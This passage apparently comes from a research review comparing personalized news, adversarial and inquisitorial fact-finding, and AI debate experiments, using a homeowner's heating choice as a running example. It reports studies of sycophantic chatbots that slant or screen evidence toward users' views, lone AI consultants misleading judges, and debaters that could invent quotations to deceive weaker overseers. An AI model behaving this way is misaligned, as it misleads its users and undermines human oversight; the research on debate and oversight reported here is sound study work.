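If the pro-boiler source recommends a heat pump, she can be certain that it suits her house. This happens 10% of the time, so consulting that source raises her chance of deciding correctly from 80% to 90%. If the other source recommends a heat pump, the probability that it suits her house rises only to one third, so she still doesn't buy one and the source is no use to her. For a neighbour who starts at 80%, only the source that favours heat pumps is useful.

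Each therefore chooses the source that shares her view, because only a surprise from that source would be strong enough to change her decision. She estimates a 90% chance that she will hear what she expects and become a little more confident. If so, the homeowner's belief falls from 0.2 to 0.11, and her neighbour's rises from 0.8 to 0.89. Both interpret the news correctly and make better decisions than they would without it.

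Hu, Li and Segal (2019), in *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation*, trace this idea to Calvert and later work by Suen and Burke. In their model, a news service seeks as much of its readers' attention as possible, and voters read only if the news is worth the effort. The service gives each voter only a recommendation for one of two candidates, because anything more would take effort to read without changing the vote. Partisan voters usually get a recommendation for their own party's candidate, with "an occasional big surprise".

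The polarization in this model is between the candidates' platforms. Voters who found the news worth reading strictly prefer to follow its recommendation, so a candidate who moves slightly toward the centre wins nobody over. When everyone gets the same news, a candidate needs to attract the median voter. When news is personalized, winning over any group of voters can help a candidate, so the group that is easiest to attract limits how far apart the platforms can be. If even that group is harder to attract than the median voter was before, personalized news lets the candidates move further apart. Hu and colleagues find that this happens under a standard measure of the effort of reading, if that effort is large enough and partisan voters have strong policy preferences. Competition between news services makes the candidates less polarized.

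A loyal AI that briefs a busy user might therefore look much like one that panders to her. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether the AI reports the rare strong evidence against her view.

### Informed about different things

People can also come to disagree more when nobody withholds evidence against their views. Perego and Yuksel (2021), in *Media Competition and Social Disagreement*, consider a policy such as a health care bill. Everyone wants better care, but people disagree about how much the bill should redistribute and how much it should add to the deficit. Each news outlet has limited space, so it must cover one aspect less to cover another more. Each reader chooses one outlet and then approves or disapproves of the bill.

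A single outlet covers only the quality of care, because everyone values that information. As competitors enter, each outlet serves a narrower audience and devotes more of its coverage to the issues that divide readers. With very many outlets, every reader finds one that covers exactly the mix of issues she cares about.

In their main model, moving from one outlet to very many makes the news roughly 41% more valuable to each reader for her own decision. But the average correlation between two readers' opinions of the bill falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Other people's votes also depend less on the quality of care, so the information they receive becomes roughly 29% less valuable to her. With three or more voters, the total value of the information falls. Society also becomes more likely to reject bills that everyone would have supported if they had known all the facts.

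The result holds only when readers have different priorities and outlets can't cover everything. A personal AI largely removes the limit on coverage because it can read every outlet, but its user still has only a few minutes for its summary. If the summary covers only what matters most to her, she is in much the same position as a reader with a perfectly tailored outlet, even though any one such summary would be hard to object to.

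Suppliers may also have reasons to keep their audiences apart. In Jann and Schottmüller's *Manufactured Ignorance* (2025), outlets make their reporting less informative so that readers find the outlets less interchangeable, which reduces price competition.

### Keeping opinion cheap to move

So far, polarization has been a side effect of how people get their news. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks when powerful groups would create it on purpose. In the model, an elite wants one of two policies in each period, and its preference can change with circumstances. It needs the support of at least half the public to enact a policy. The elite can pay to shift public support, but the cost rises disproportionately with the size of the shift.

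With a single elite, support never moves away from an even split. Suppose enacting the right policy is worth 1 to the elite, shifting support by 20 percentage points costs 1, and costs grow with the square of the shift. The elite wants policy X now, which has 65% support, but is equally likely to want policy Y in the next and last period. Although X already has a majority, the elite lowers its support to 60%, because if it later wants Y, it will have to shift support by only 10 points instead of 15. With more periods, the same incentive remains, and once support reaches 50% the elite keeps it there.

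Rivalry can reverse this. Suppose two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. If the first leaves support for X at 65%, the second can bring it down to 50% at little expense and enact Y. The first elite therefore raises support to 70%, where its rival would have to spend as much to overturn the majority as it would gain by doing so. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock".

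The table shows what happens as persuasion gets cheaper. It leaves out discounting, and the elite in power wants X in the current period.

| Cost of shifting support by 20 points | One elite, starting at 65% | One elite, starting at 80% | First of two rival elites, starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves to 60% | stays at 80% | moves to 70% |
| 0.25 | moves to 60% | moves to 70% | moves to 90% |
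| 0.1 | moves to 60% | moves to 70% | stays at 65% |

Cheaper persuasion makes it worthwhile for a single elite to break up even a large majority. With two competing elites, it can lead to either a large majority or an even split. When the cost falls to a quarter, the first elite has to build a 90% majority to be safe from its rival, and can afford to. When the cost falls to a tenth, no majority is safe, so the first elite doesn't try to build one, and its rival will bring support down to 50% whenever it needs to. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, opinion likewise often stays where it is when persuasion is expensive and converges on an even split when it is cheap.

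Kunievsky measures polarization by how close the public is to an even split, not by how far apart people's beliefs are. Two neighbours with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.49 would count as fully polarized if they supported different policies, just like neighbours at 0.99 and 0.01. A 90% majority counts as cohesion even if an elite created it to constrain its rival.

The public in this model has no protective AIs. If it did, and they made opinion harder to shift, the effect would be like raising the cost of persuasion. A single elite would move opinion toward an even split more slowly, but one of two rival elites could find it easier to lock in a majority.

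### Evidence from AI assistants

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether agreeable assistants polarize people. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

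The standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. The chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with right answers. A version instructed to be more supportive narrowed the gap less, but it didn't widen it compared with having no chatbot.

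Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn from the chatbot while allowing for its usual slant, much as the neighbours who know their AI's rule stay at 0.5. This would explain why the extra slant, which users had no reason to expect, did affect them, and why the views of people who seldom used AI converged less. The chatbot's screening was also only partial, and about 38% of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning. Participants rated the more supportive version as less useful and less enjoyable, so demand may not push developers toward complete screening.

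Users did much worse when they couldn't easily see the selection. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. People guessed a rule, and a chatbot then showed them another example. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the sequence 8, 10, 12 would fit the guess without showing whether it was right.

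| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% |
| Instructions to fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Instructions to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| At random from sequences that obey the rule | 29.5% |

Batista and Griffiths prove that even a perfect reasoner will grow more certain of her guess without getting closer to the truth if she thinks that examples chosen to fit the guess are a fair sample. Their results also suggest that an AI shouldn't simply argue against whatever its user believes, since random examples helped about twice as many people as contradictory ones.

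Few of the tasks in either experiment were political. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard chatbots on attitudes to four highly polarized issues, although chatbots instructed to agree or disagree sometimes shifted those attitudes. The AI conversations that Hewitt and colleagues studied didn't narrow the partisan gap.

Chatbots can narrow political disagreement when that is their goal. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials with Americans. In the first, 811 people rated their support for aid to Ukraine on a seven-point scale, then talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. One version of the chatbot tried to move them to the midpoint, which was to keep aid at its current level. It reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and an effect remained a month later.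 But the control chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions, so part of the difference could come from it hardening those opinions.

The second trial, on immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders who could earn a $1 bonus and with a written list of the same arguments. All three reduced polarization by about 10 points, with no significant difference between them. Participants enjoyed the chatbot more, but none of the three changed how much money they gave to someone who disagreed with them.

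Another experiment, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), found that chatbot conversations reduced polarization when people encountered disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other side. In the experiment in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 Americans argued for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or in an essay, and the effect on their attitudes toward the other side depended on the format.

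Walter's chatbots were persuading AIs that aimed to move people toward the midpoint of a scale, which isn't necessarily the right answer. A protective AI that steered its user there without being asked would be putting someone else's aim ahead of hers. The written list avoids this problem because it gave arguments against both sides' positions and left readers to judge them. An AI that screened out unwelcome evidence would remove the half of the list that argued against its user's position.

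## Adversarial and inquisitorial fact-finding

The homeowner and the heat pump company could give the question to one neutral AI, which would gather the evidence and report what it found, instead of using separate AIs. Courts have long faced a similar choice. In an adversarial procedure, typical of England and the United States, each party finds and presents its own evidence, and a judge or jury decides on that basis. In an inquisitorial procedure, typical of continental Europe and Latin America, the judge takes charge of the evidence by summoning and questioning witnesses and appointing experts. Proposals for AI debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, follow the adversarial model.

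Inquisitorial and adversarial procedures distort evidence differently, as Damaska explains in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. A continental judge reads a file on the case before questioning anyone, and the tentative theory formed from it can make contrary testimony harder to accept. In an adversarial trial, lawyers talk to their witnesses beforehand, and the witnesses may unconsciously fill gaps in their memories with what the lawyer seems to expect. A neutral AI might also favor its early theory, as the judge does, but its users could run it again from scratch with the evidence in a different order.

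Real courts mix the two procedures. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) argue that the American and continental systems share the same basic method of gathering facts and differ mainly in what the parties do before trial, how they obtain evidence from each other, how involved the judge is and how the court examines witnesses. Parisi (2000), in *Rent-Seeking through Litigation*, likewise models the choice as a continuous scale between the two. The extremes are still useful for working out where each procedure's accuracy comes from.

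### Who loses when nobody proves anything

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, show that a decision maker can need only one party, rather than two opposed ones, if the decision maker knows what that party could prove and what it wants. Suppose an official rates heat pumps whose true ratings are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and everyone knows that the manufacturers can prove the true ratings for free. If the official gave unproven pumps a 50, manufacturers of pumps above 50 would prove their ratings. Unproven pumps would then average 25, so manufacturers of pumps above 25 would prove theirs too, and so on until the official rated any unproven pump zero.

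An official who doesn't know what the manufacturer could prove can't reason this way. A boiler company could still supply a fact the manufacturer leaves out, as it did for the naive buyer, but often nobody knows the missing fact.

The decision maker then needs a burden of proof, a rule that determines which party loses if neither proves its case. Shin (1998) argues in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that this rule makes the adversarial procedure better than relying on an investigator who is, on average, as well informed as the parties.

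In a simplified example, half of 100 houses are suitable for a heat pump. The heat pump company has proof of whether a house is suitable for 80% of the houses, and the boiler company has it for 40%, independently of each other. Each publishes only the proof that helps it. The heat pump company proves that 40 houses are suitable, and the boiler company proves that 20 are not. That leaves 40 houses, of which 10 are suitable and 30 are not. An official who puts the burden of proof on the heat pump company treats all 40 as unsuitable and judges 90 of the 100 houses correctly. A neutral investigator with proof for 60% of the houses, the average of the two companies, has to guess about the other 40 and judges 80 correctly in total.

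The official can learn from the companies' silence because one company knows more than the other. If both had proof about 60% of houses, the official would learn nothing from silence and would also be right 80% of the time. If the official mistakenly put the burden of proof on the boiler company, accuracy would fall to 70%. An investigator who could demand both companies' files would do best, at 94%, because neither company could hide evidence.

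The official may not need the power to make a binding promise about who loses. Emons and Fluet consider cases in which proof is costly and any of several rules for how to treat silence would be reasonable if the parties expected it. Announcing one of these rules at the start can then be enough to make the parties act on it. A protective AI could similarly publish the rule "no proof, no purchase."

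### Paying people to look

Someone has to gather evidence before anyone can disclose or conceal it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that it can cost less to motivate two partisans than one investigator who has to look for evidence on both sides.

Suppose a housing association can install heat pumps, install new boilers or keep its old heating. It will replace the heating only if research finds a good case for one replacement and none for the other. Each search costs the researcher £1,000 worth of effort and finds a good case one time in four. The association can't observe this effort, so it pays the researcher according to what it decides.

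- **One investigator** gets a bonus if the association makes either change. Searching for one option leads to a change 25% of the time. Searching for both raises this only to 37.5%, because two good cases cancel out. To make the second search worthwhile, the bonus has to be £8,000, which costs the association £3,000 on average.
- **Two advocates** each get a bonus only if the association chooses their option, which happens 18.75% of the time for each. A bonus of £5,333 is enough, and the two together cost £2,000 on average, the same as their effort.

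If each search succeeded half the time, no bonus would get the investigator to do both searches. An investigator who could stop after finding one good case would always stop, because finding a second would cancel the bonus.

*Partisan Advocates* extends this result to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014) compares the accuracy of the two procedures when a judge or the advocates must first acquire the information, and finds that advocates put in more effort. The extra effort may not help the judge much if the advocates hide half of what they find.

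The argument about pay is weaker for AI. An AI that faithfully does what its principal wants doesn't need a bonus to search for evidence on both sides, so telling it to do so may be enough. Somebody still has to pay for the computing, though, and a user who can't judge how thorough the search was may pay for too little.

### When one-sided evidence adds up to the truth

Even people who don't realise that evidence is selective can reach the right answer. In Froeb and Kobayashi's *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (1996), a jury starts out biased and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each party has presented only what suits it. The jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

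Adversarial fact-finding works because evidence is easier to find for the side closer to the truth. Suppose heat pumps suit three houses in four, and a heat pump company and a boiler company can each test a house for £75. The heat pump company spends £100 on average to find a favourable result, while the boiler company spends £300 to find an unfavourable one. If moving the jury's estimate by one percentage point is worth £80 to either company, the heat pump company publishes 15 favourable results and the boiler company publishes five unfavourable ones. The jury counts 15 favourable results out of 20 and correctly concludes that heat pumps suit 75% of houses.

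If the jury starts as though it had already seen three bad results, the boiler company publishes only two, and the estimate stays at 75%. If the jury starts as though it had seen eight, the boiler company publishes nothing, the heat pump company publishes about 17 results, and the estimate falls to about 68%.

Unequal costs distort the jury's estimate more. If tests cost the boiler company twice as much, the estimate rises to about 86%. Even when the procedure works, it is wasteful, because the companies together test 40 houses but publish only 20 results, whereas a neutral investigator could publish all 40. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare an estimate based on each side's most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator's average, and find that neither is always better.

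The result also depends on the parties competing with facts. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) finds that when parties instead compete with interpretations of the same facts, decisions favour the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This bias disappears as the evidence grows or as the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits the facts.

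Unverifiable facts are a problem for both adversarial and inquisitorial procedures, but having an opponent helps somewhat. Emons and Fluet report that parties who can falsify evidence have less reason to do so when they face an opponent than when they testify alone.

### The cost of the fight

The economist Gordon Tullock objected that in an adversarial trial, the side trying to mislead the court does much of the spending. Each side also spends partly to offset the other's spending. Suppose a dispute is worth £10,000 and the party that spends more wins, except that the judge's own findings give the party in the right a head start.

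| Head start from the judge's findings | Spent by both parties on average | Right party wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | £10,000 | 50% |
| £5,000 | £5,000 | 62.5% |
| £8,000 | £2,000 | 82% |

With no head start, the parties spend as much as the dispute is worth, and each is equally likely to win. The adversarial procedure does worst in this case, because the parties' spending reveals nothing, while the judge's findings always favor the correct side. In a laboratory version of this contest, when the head start was larger, subjects spent less and defendants who had taken care to avoid harm won more often. Subjects also settled fewer cases out of court, presumably because a trial cost less.

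Demougin and Deffains view the adversarial procedure's costs more favourably in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*. In their model, it always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial procedure. But each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation, which can lead to too little justice and large inequalities. An inquisitorial procedure lets the state decide how much to spend on every case, so the homeowner with a cheap AI would have reason to want a public investigator.

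### Questioning the other side

A party can try to show that its opponent is hiding something instead of finding evidence of its own. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models this as a persuasion contest. In the model, the cross-examiner chooses the most damaging questions possible, even when the witness is honest.

For example, suppose ten plaintiffs present similar evidence. Six deserve to win, and the other four have hidden something that would defeat their cases. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all ten and is right about six. With cross-examination, the defence trips up three of the honest plaintiffs and three of the dishonest ones. Those six are now as likely to be dishonest as honest, and the court finds against them. It is still right about six of the ten cases, but three of its four mistakes hurt honest plaintiffs.

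Plaintiffs who expect this have less reason to gather evidence, and so has the defence, which can now win by asking questions. Cross-examination alone therefore tends to make decisions less accurate. The remedy is to let the plaintiff's own lawyer ask follow-up questions. If these restore the credibility of two of the honest plaintiffs and one of the dishonest ones, the court finds for those three as well and decides seven cases correctly. Fluet and Lanzi find that questioning by the court can have the same effect. A protective AI that questions a seller's AI should probably let the seller's AI explain its answers, or the homeowner may turn down a heat pump that suits her.

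### Law students and referees

The psychologist John Thibaut, the lawyer Laurens Walker and their colleague Allan Lind ran some of the first experiments on adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. In one published in 1972, which Damaska describes, college students judged a man who had responded violently to an assault in a tavern. The students heard fifty statements, half suggesting that he had acted in lawful self-defence and half that he hadn't. Either one person read out all the statements, or a "prosecution" and a "defence" each read half.

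The experimenters had led half the students to expect guilt. Significantly more of these students found the man guilty when one person read everything. For the other students, the procedure made no significant difference. Damaska objects that nobody knew the correct verdict, so the students who resisted their bias may have been the ones who got it wrong. The students also heard the statements as settled facts, whereas real judges must decide which witnesses to believe.

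*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) reports an experiment in which 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers. They bought facts about a case, each costing more than the last, and chose which to pass on to a judge. Half the students were partisans, who believed their pay depended partly on winning. The experimenters told the others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of facts that favoured a student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

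Partisans searched harder only when the facts were against them, buying about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students in the same position. They also gave the judge almost no facts that hurt their side. The table shows the balance of facts that reached the judge, with side A's share first.

| Facts the students found | Two neutral students | Partisan for A, neutral opponent | Two opposed partisans |
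|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

The judge received about the same number of different facts, 18 to 20, in every arrangement, so rivalry didn't increase the number. It did help whichever side had the weaker evidence. Lind and colleagues point out that this is useful if the early findings happen to be unrepresentative, because neutral students pass such errors straight on to the judge. If the findings are representative, the judge underestimates the stronger case. The experimenters chose the balance of evidence, so the results can't show which of these happens more often in real cases.

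The middle column shows that if the homeowner's AI tries to be even-handed while the company's AI is partisan, balanced evidence looks to her like 60–40 in the company's favour.

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek (2000) ran an experiment in which one party deserved to lose and knew a hidden fact that would discredit its case. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the questioning and a referee only listened and decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee asked the questions. When only the guilty party knew anything about the hidden fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the other party had a clue to it, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts, presumably because that party knew what to ask, while the referee had to guess.

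*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) tests Shin's theory on cases in which the decisive fact never came out. The theory predicts that an adversarial referee will draw the right conclusion from silence. Referees didn't reason that way, and the adversarial ones were less accurate than the inquisitorial ones and more inclined to split the money evenly. In the example with 100 houses, splitting the difference would mean ignoring the information that 30 of the 40 unreported houses are unsuitable. A protective AI could do this calculation for its user if it knew how well informed each company was.

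Another experiment was more favourable to competing parties. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competition led two expert witnesses to tell the truth and improved jurors' decisions.

### Choosing and correcting a neutral AI

If the heat pump company chose the neutral AI, it could pick one whose methods favoured heat pumps, just as the prosecutor picks a favourable investigation.

Kim (2017), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, finds a trade-off between experts chosen by a party and experts chosen by the judge. Given the same amount of advice, a judge decides more accurately with her own expert, but she may be reluctant to pay for one when a party would. A consumer organisation could solve part of this problem by choosing one AI for thousands of homeowners and spreading the cost. People may still want their own advocate. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial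 or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects invariably prefer adversarial procedures, whichever system their country uses.

A shared AI would also repeat its mistakes. If it misread the data on cold weather, it could give thousands of households the same bad advice, and they might have no evidence of their own to challenge it with. Iossa and Palumbo, in *Information provision and monitoring of the decision maker*, study a decision maker who may abuse their discretion and whose decisions the losing party can appeal. They find that appeals are a better check when the parties supply the information than when an independent investigator does.

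The two procedures can be combined. In the example with 100 houses, a neutral AI with correct findings about 60 of them is right 80% of the time. If the companies can then add their own proof and the burden stays on the heat pump company, accuracy rises to 96%.

Appeals would correct some of the AI's mistakes, but more of those that hurt the company with more proof. Suppose the AI reports on 600 of 1,000 houses and gets 60 wrong, rejecting 30 suitable houses and approving 30 unsuitable ones. The heat pump company has proof for 80% of the houses, so it can overturn 24 of the wrongful rejections. The boiler company has proof for only 40%, so it can overturn 12 of the wrongful approvals. That leaves 24 mistakes, 18 of which favour the heat pump company.

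## Experiments in which people judge between two AI advocates

AI safety researchers have studied contests between AI advocates for a different purpose, to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question while a person decides between them.

### Debate and consultancy

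In a debate, the experimenters assign one AI the right answer and another the wrong one, and a judge hears both and chooses between the answers. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer chosen at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

The resemblance is loose. The AIs can argue from what they know or can read, but they can't order an investigation that would settle the question. The judge learns nothing from which side a consultant argues, because it is assigned at random, whereas a homeowner knows that a heat pump company will always argue for heat pumps. In a debate, one of the AIs always defends the right answer, but if the homeowner would do best to insulate her house and keep her old heating, neither the heat pump company nor the boiler company has a reason to tell her.

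### Stories the judge can't read

The first experiments were discouraging. In 2022, people debated questions about long stories in one or two turns, and judges who hadn't read the stories became no more accurate. In a 2023 experiment, debates between skilled people helped judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. The questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which the AIs could read and the judges couldn't. The AIs could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. For every argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and a second copy that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive. A consultant, arguing alone, could write twice as much per turn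 as a debater, so judges had about the same amount to read in both formats.

| Judge | No help | One AI, right half the time | Two opposed AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who could read the stories scored about 89% on similar questions in earlier research, so the debates came close to revealing everything the judges needed. The conditions were unusually close to those in the theory, since either debater could look up the passage that exposed the other and neither could pass off an invented quotation as genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without the software that checked quotations, a debater could make up a different story. Their AI judge needed careful instructions to benefit from these checks. With the first prompts they tried, the judge gave invented quotations as much weight as genuine ones, and a protective AI could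 share this weakness.

Human judges chose wrongly in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In about three quarters of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the AI and couldn't tell whether it was hiding anything. In two thirds of the debate errors, the AI defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

When Khan and colleagues made the AIs more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. People also judged debates between stronger models more accurately than debates between weaker ones. More persuasive AIs therefore seem to help the judge when both sides have one.

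Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped all but the weakest judge, although giving the judge the text helped more. When the debaters had no such text, as with questions on mathematics or general knowledge, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

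Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it had picked as correct. Judges who heard only that AI were just as convinced by its wrong answers as by its right ones. When an opponent argued against it, judges caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers.

### People who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs when the debaters have no hidden text. They analysed the answers of 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes.

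Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The participant then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research into such flights and gave up. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or a consultancy with one copy, the participant chose between the specific statements again. Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words.

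| | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| – general belief right | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 → 66 |
| – general belief wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 → 70 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| – general belief right | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 58 → 73 |
| – general belief wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57 → 74 |

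After debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong. After consultancies, in which a single AI argued for an answer, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet confidence rose more than it did after debates. As in Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz, a lone persuader made people much more confident without making them better informed.

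After debate, people's accuracy was still only 57.6%, a little better than a coin toss, and most people who began with the wrong general belief still gave the wrong answer. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The better evidence for debate is that far more people switched to the right answer than to the wrong one. If they had merely been guessing again, many more of the changes would have been in the wrong direction.

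After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people a different question on the same topic. These people answered correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their first question, but this result is too uncertain to show that the correction carried over to the second question.

### Claims about COVID-19

People often hold stronger views on controversial subjects. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics, selected from 650 candidates. They judged claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and could ask questions. GPT-4o played all the advocates and could cite reference sources.

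Before hearing any arguments, people judged about 62% of the claims correctly. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The consultancy average hides two large and opposite effects, which can be worked out from the study's detailed results:

| People's view of COVID-19 | Right after a debate | Right after one AI argued for the right answer | Right after one AI argued for the wrong answer |
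|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 71% | 86% | 29% |
| Sceptical | 69% | 82% | 47% |
| All | 70% | 84% | 37% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. But a lone AI misled people with mainstream views much more easily, so adding an opponent made more difference for them. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps sceptics were also warier of the AI, though we can't tell from the figures.

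The table also suggests that a homeowner may do better with one loyal, well-informed AI adviser than with two companies' advocates. If people reacted to a single AI as they did to the consultants, one that argued for the right answer about 70% of the time would leave them as accurate as a debate did, and a more reliable one would leave them more accurate.

### When the judge is an AI

If the homeowner's own AI reads both sides' arguments and recommends a decision, it takes the judge's place. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating particular people were 78.5% accurate after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona.

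In Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the AI judges already knew many of the answers, so they had less to gain than the people did. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to start from a right or wrong general belief, debate improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's.

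An opponent can help an AI judge accept right answers as well as reject wrong ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one AI proposed an answer and another criticised it. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 on one set of problems, adding the critic made the judge agree with right answers 33 percentage points more often and with wrong ones 9 points more often. In two other pairings, the critic helped mainly by exposing wrong answers, and in two more it made no clear difference.

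Very weak judges may need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which the two AIs work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge was 6.3 points more accurate with this procedure, while stronger judges were about three points less accurate. Two companies competing for a sale have little reason to cooperate like this, though the homeowner could ask two AIs of her own to do it.

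### Juries

Several judges can do better than one. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read debates on the same question. A majority vote gave the right answer in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the latter being the highest for any arrangement with human judges.

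Much of this comes from simple averaging. In the experiments that supplied the votes, people were right about 59% of the time after a debate, and a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time. Discussing the question in small groups did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Khan and colleagues found a larger benefit on the hidden stories. Combining up to six judgments, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge read a newly generated debate, so the gain may come partly from having several debates as well as several judges. A protective AI could get some of this benefit by running the same argument several times.

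Panels of AI judges were less useful. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion moved judges toward the majority, and the minority switched more often when it was right. With three judges, a right minority switched 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7%. With seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. In panels that mixed models and personas, the minority switched more often when it was wrong. With seven judges, a wrong minority switched 27.8% of the time and a right one 11.1%. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. A homeowner who wants a second opinion from an AI would therefore probably do better to ask a different model than another copy of the same one.

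### When one advocate is stronger

In all these experiments with human judges, both debaters were copies of the same model with the same word limit. Khan and colleagues define a judge's accuracy as accuracy in debates between identical copies, as does *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). The results therefore show what happens when both sides have equal resources, though people worry more about contests where resources are unequal.

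Unequal debaters have met in front of AI judges. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, each of whom argued for both the right and the wrong answers, and rated them as chess players are rated. GPT-4-Turbo's best-of-16 version scored 141 and GPT-3.5's scored −60. By the standard formula, the stronger one should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−201/400)) ≈ 76%

of their debates. If only the truth mattered, each would win half, because each defends the right answer half the time. Even if the stronger debater won every debate in which it was right, it would also have to win 52% of those in which it was wrong to reach 76%. The judge could then be right at most 74% of the time.

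Length alone can create such an advantage. In a smaller tournament, GPT-4-Turbo rated debaters who wrote 300 words higher than those who wrote 100. Kenton and colleagues also noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities suggested, and suspect that models prefer arguments from their own family. If the homeowner's AI and the heat pump company's AI came from the same developer, her AI might favor the company for that reason alone.

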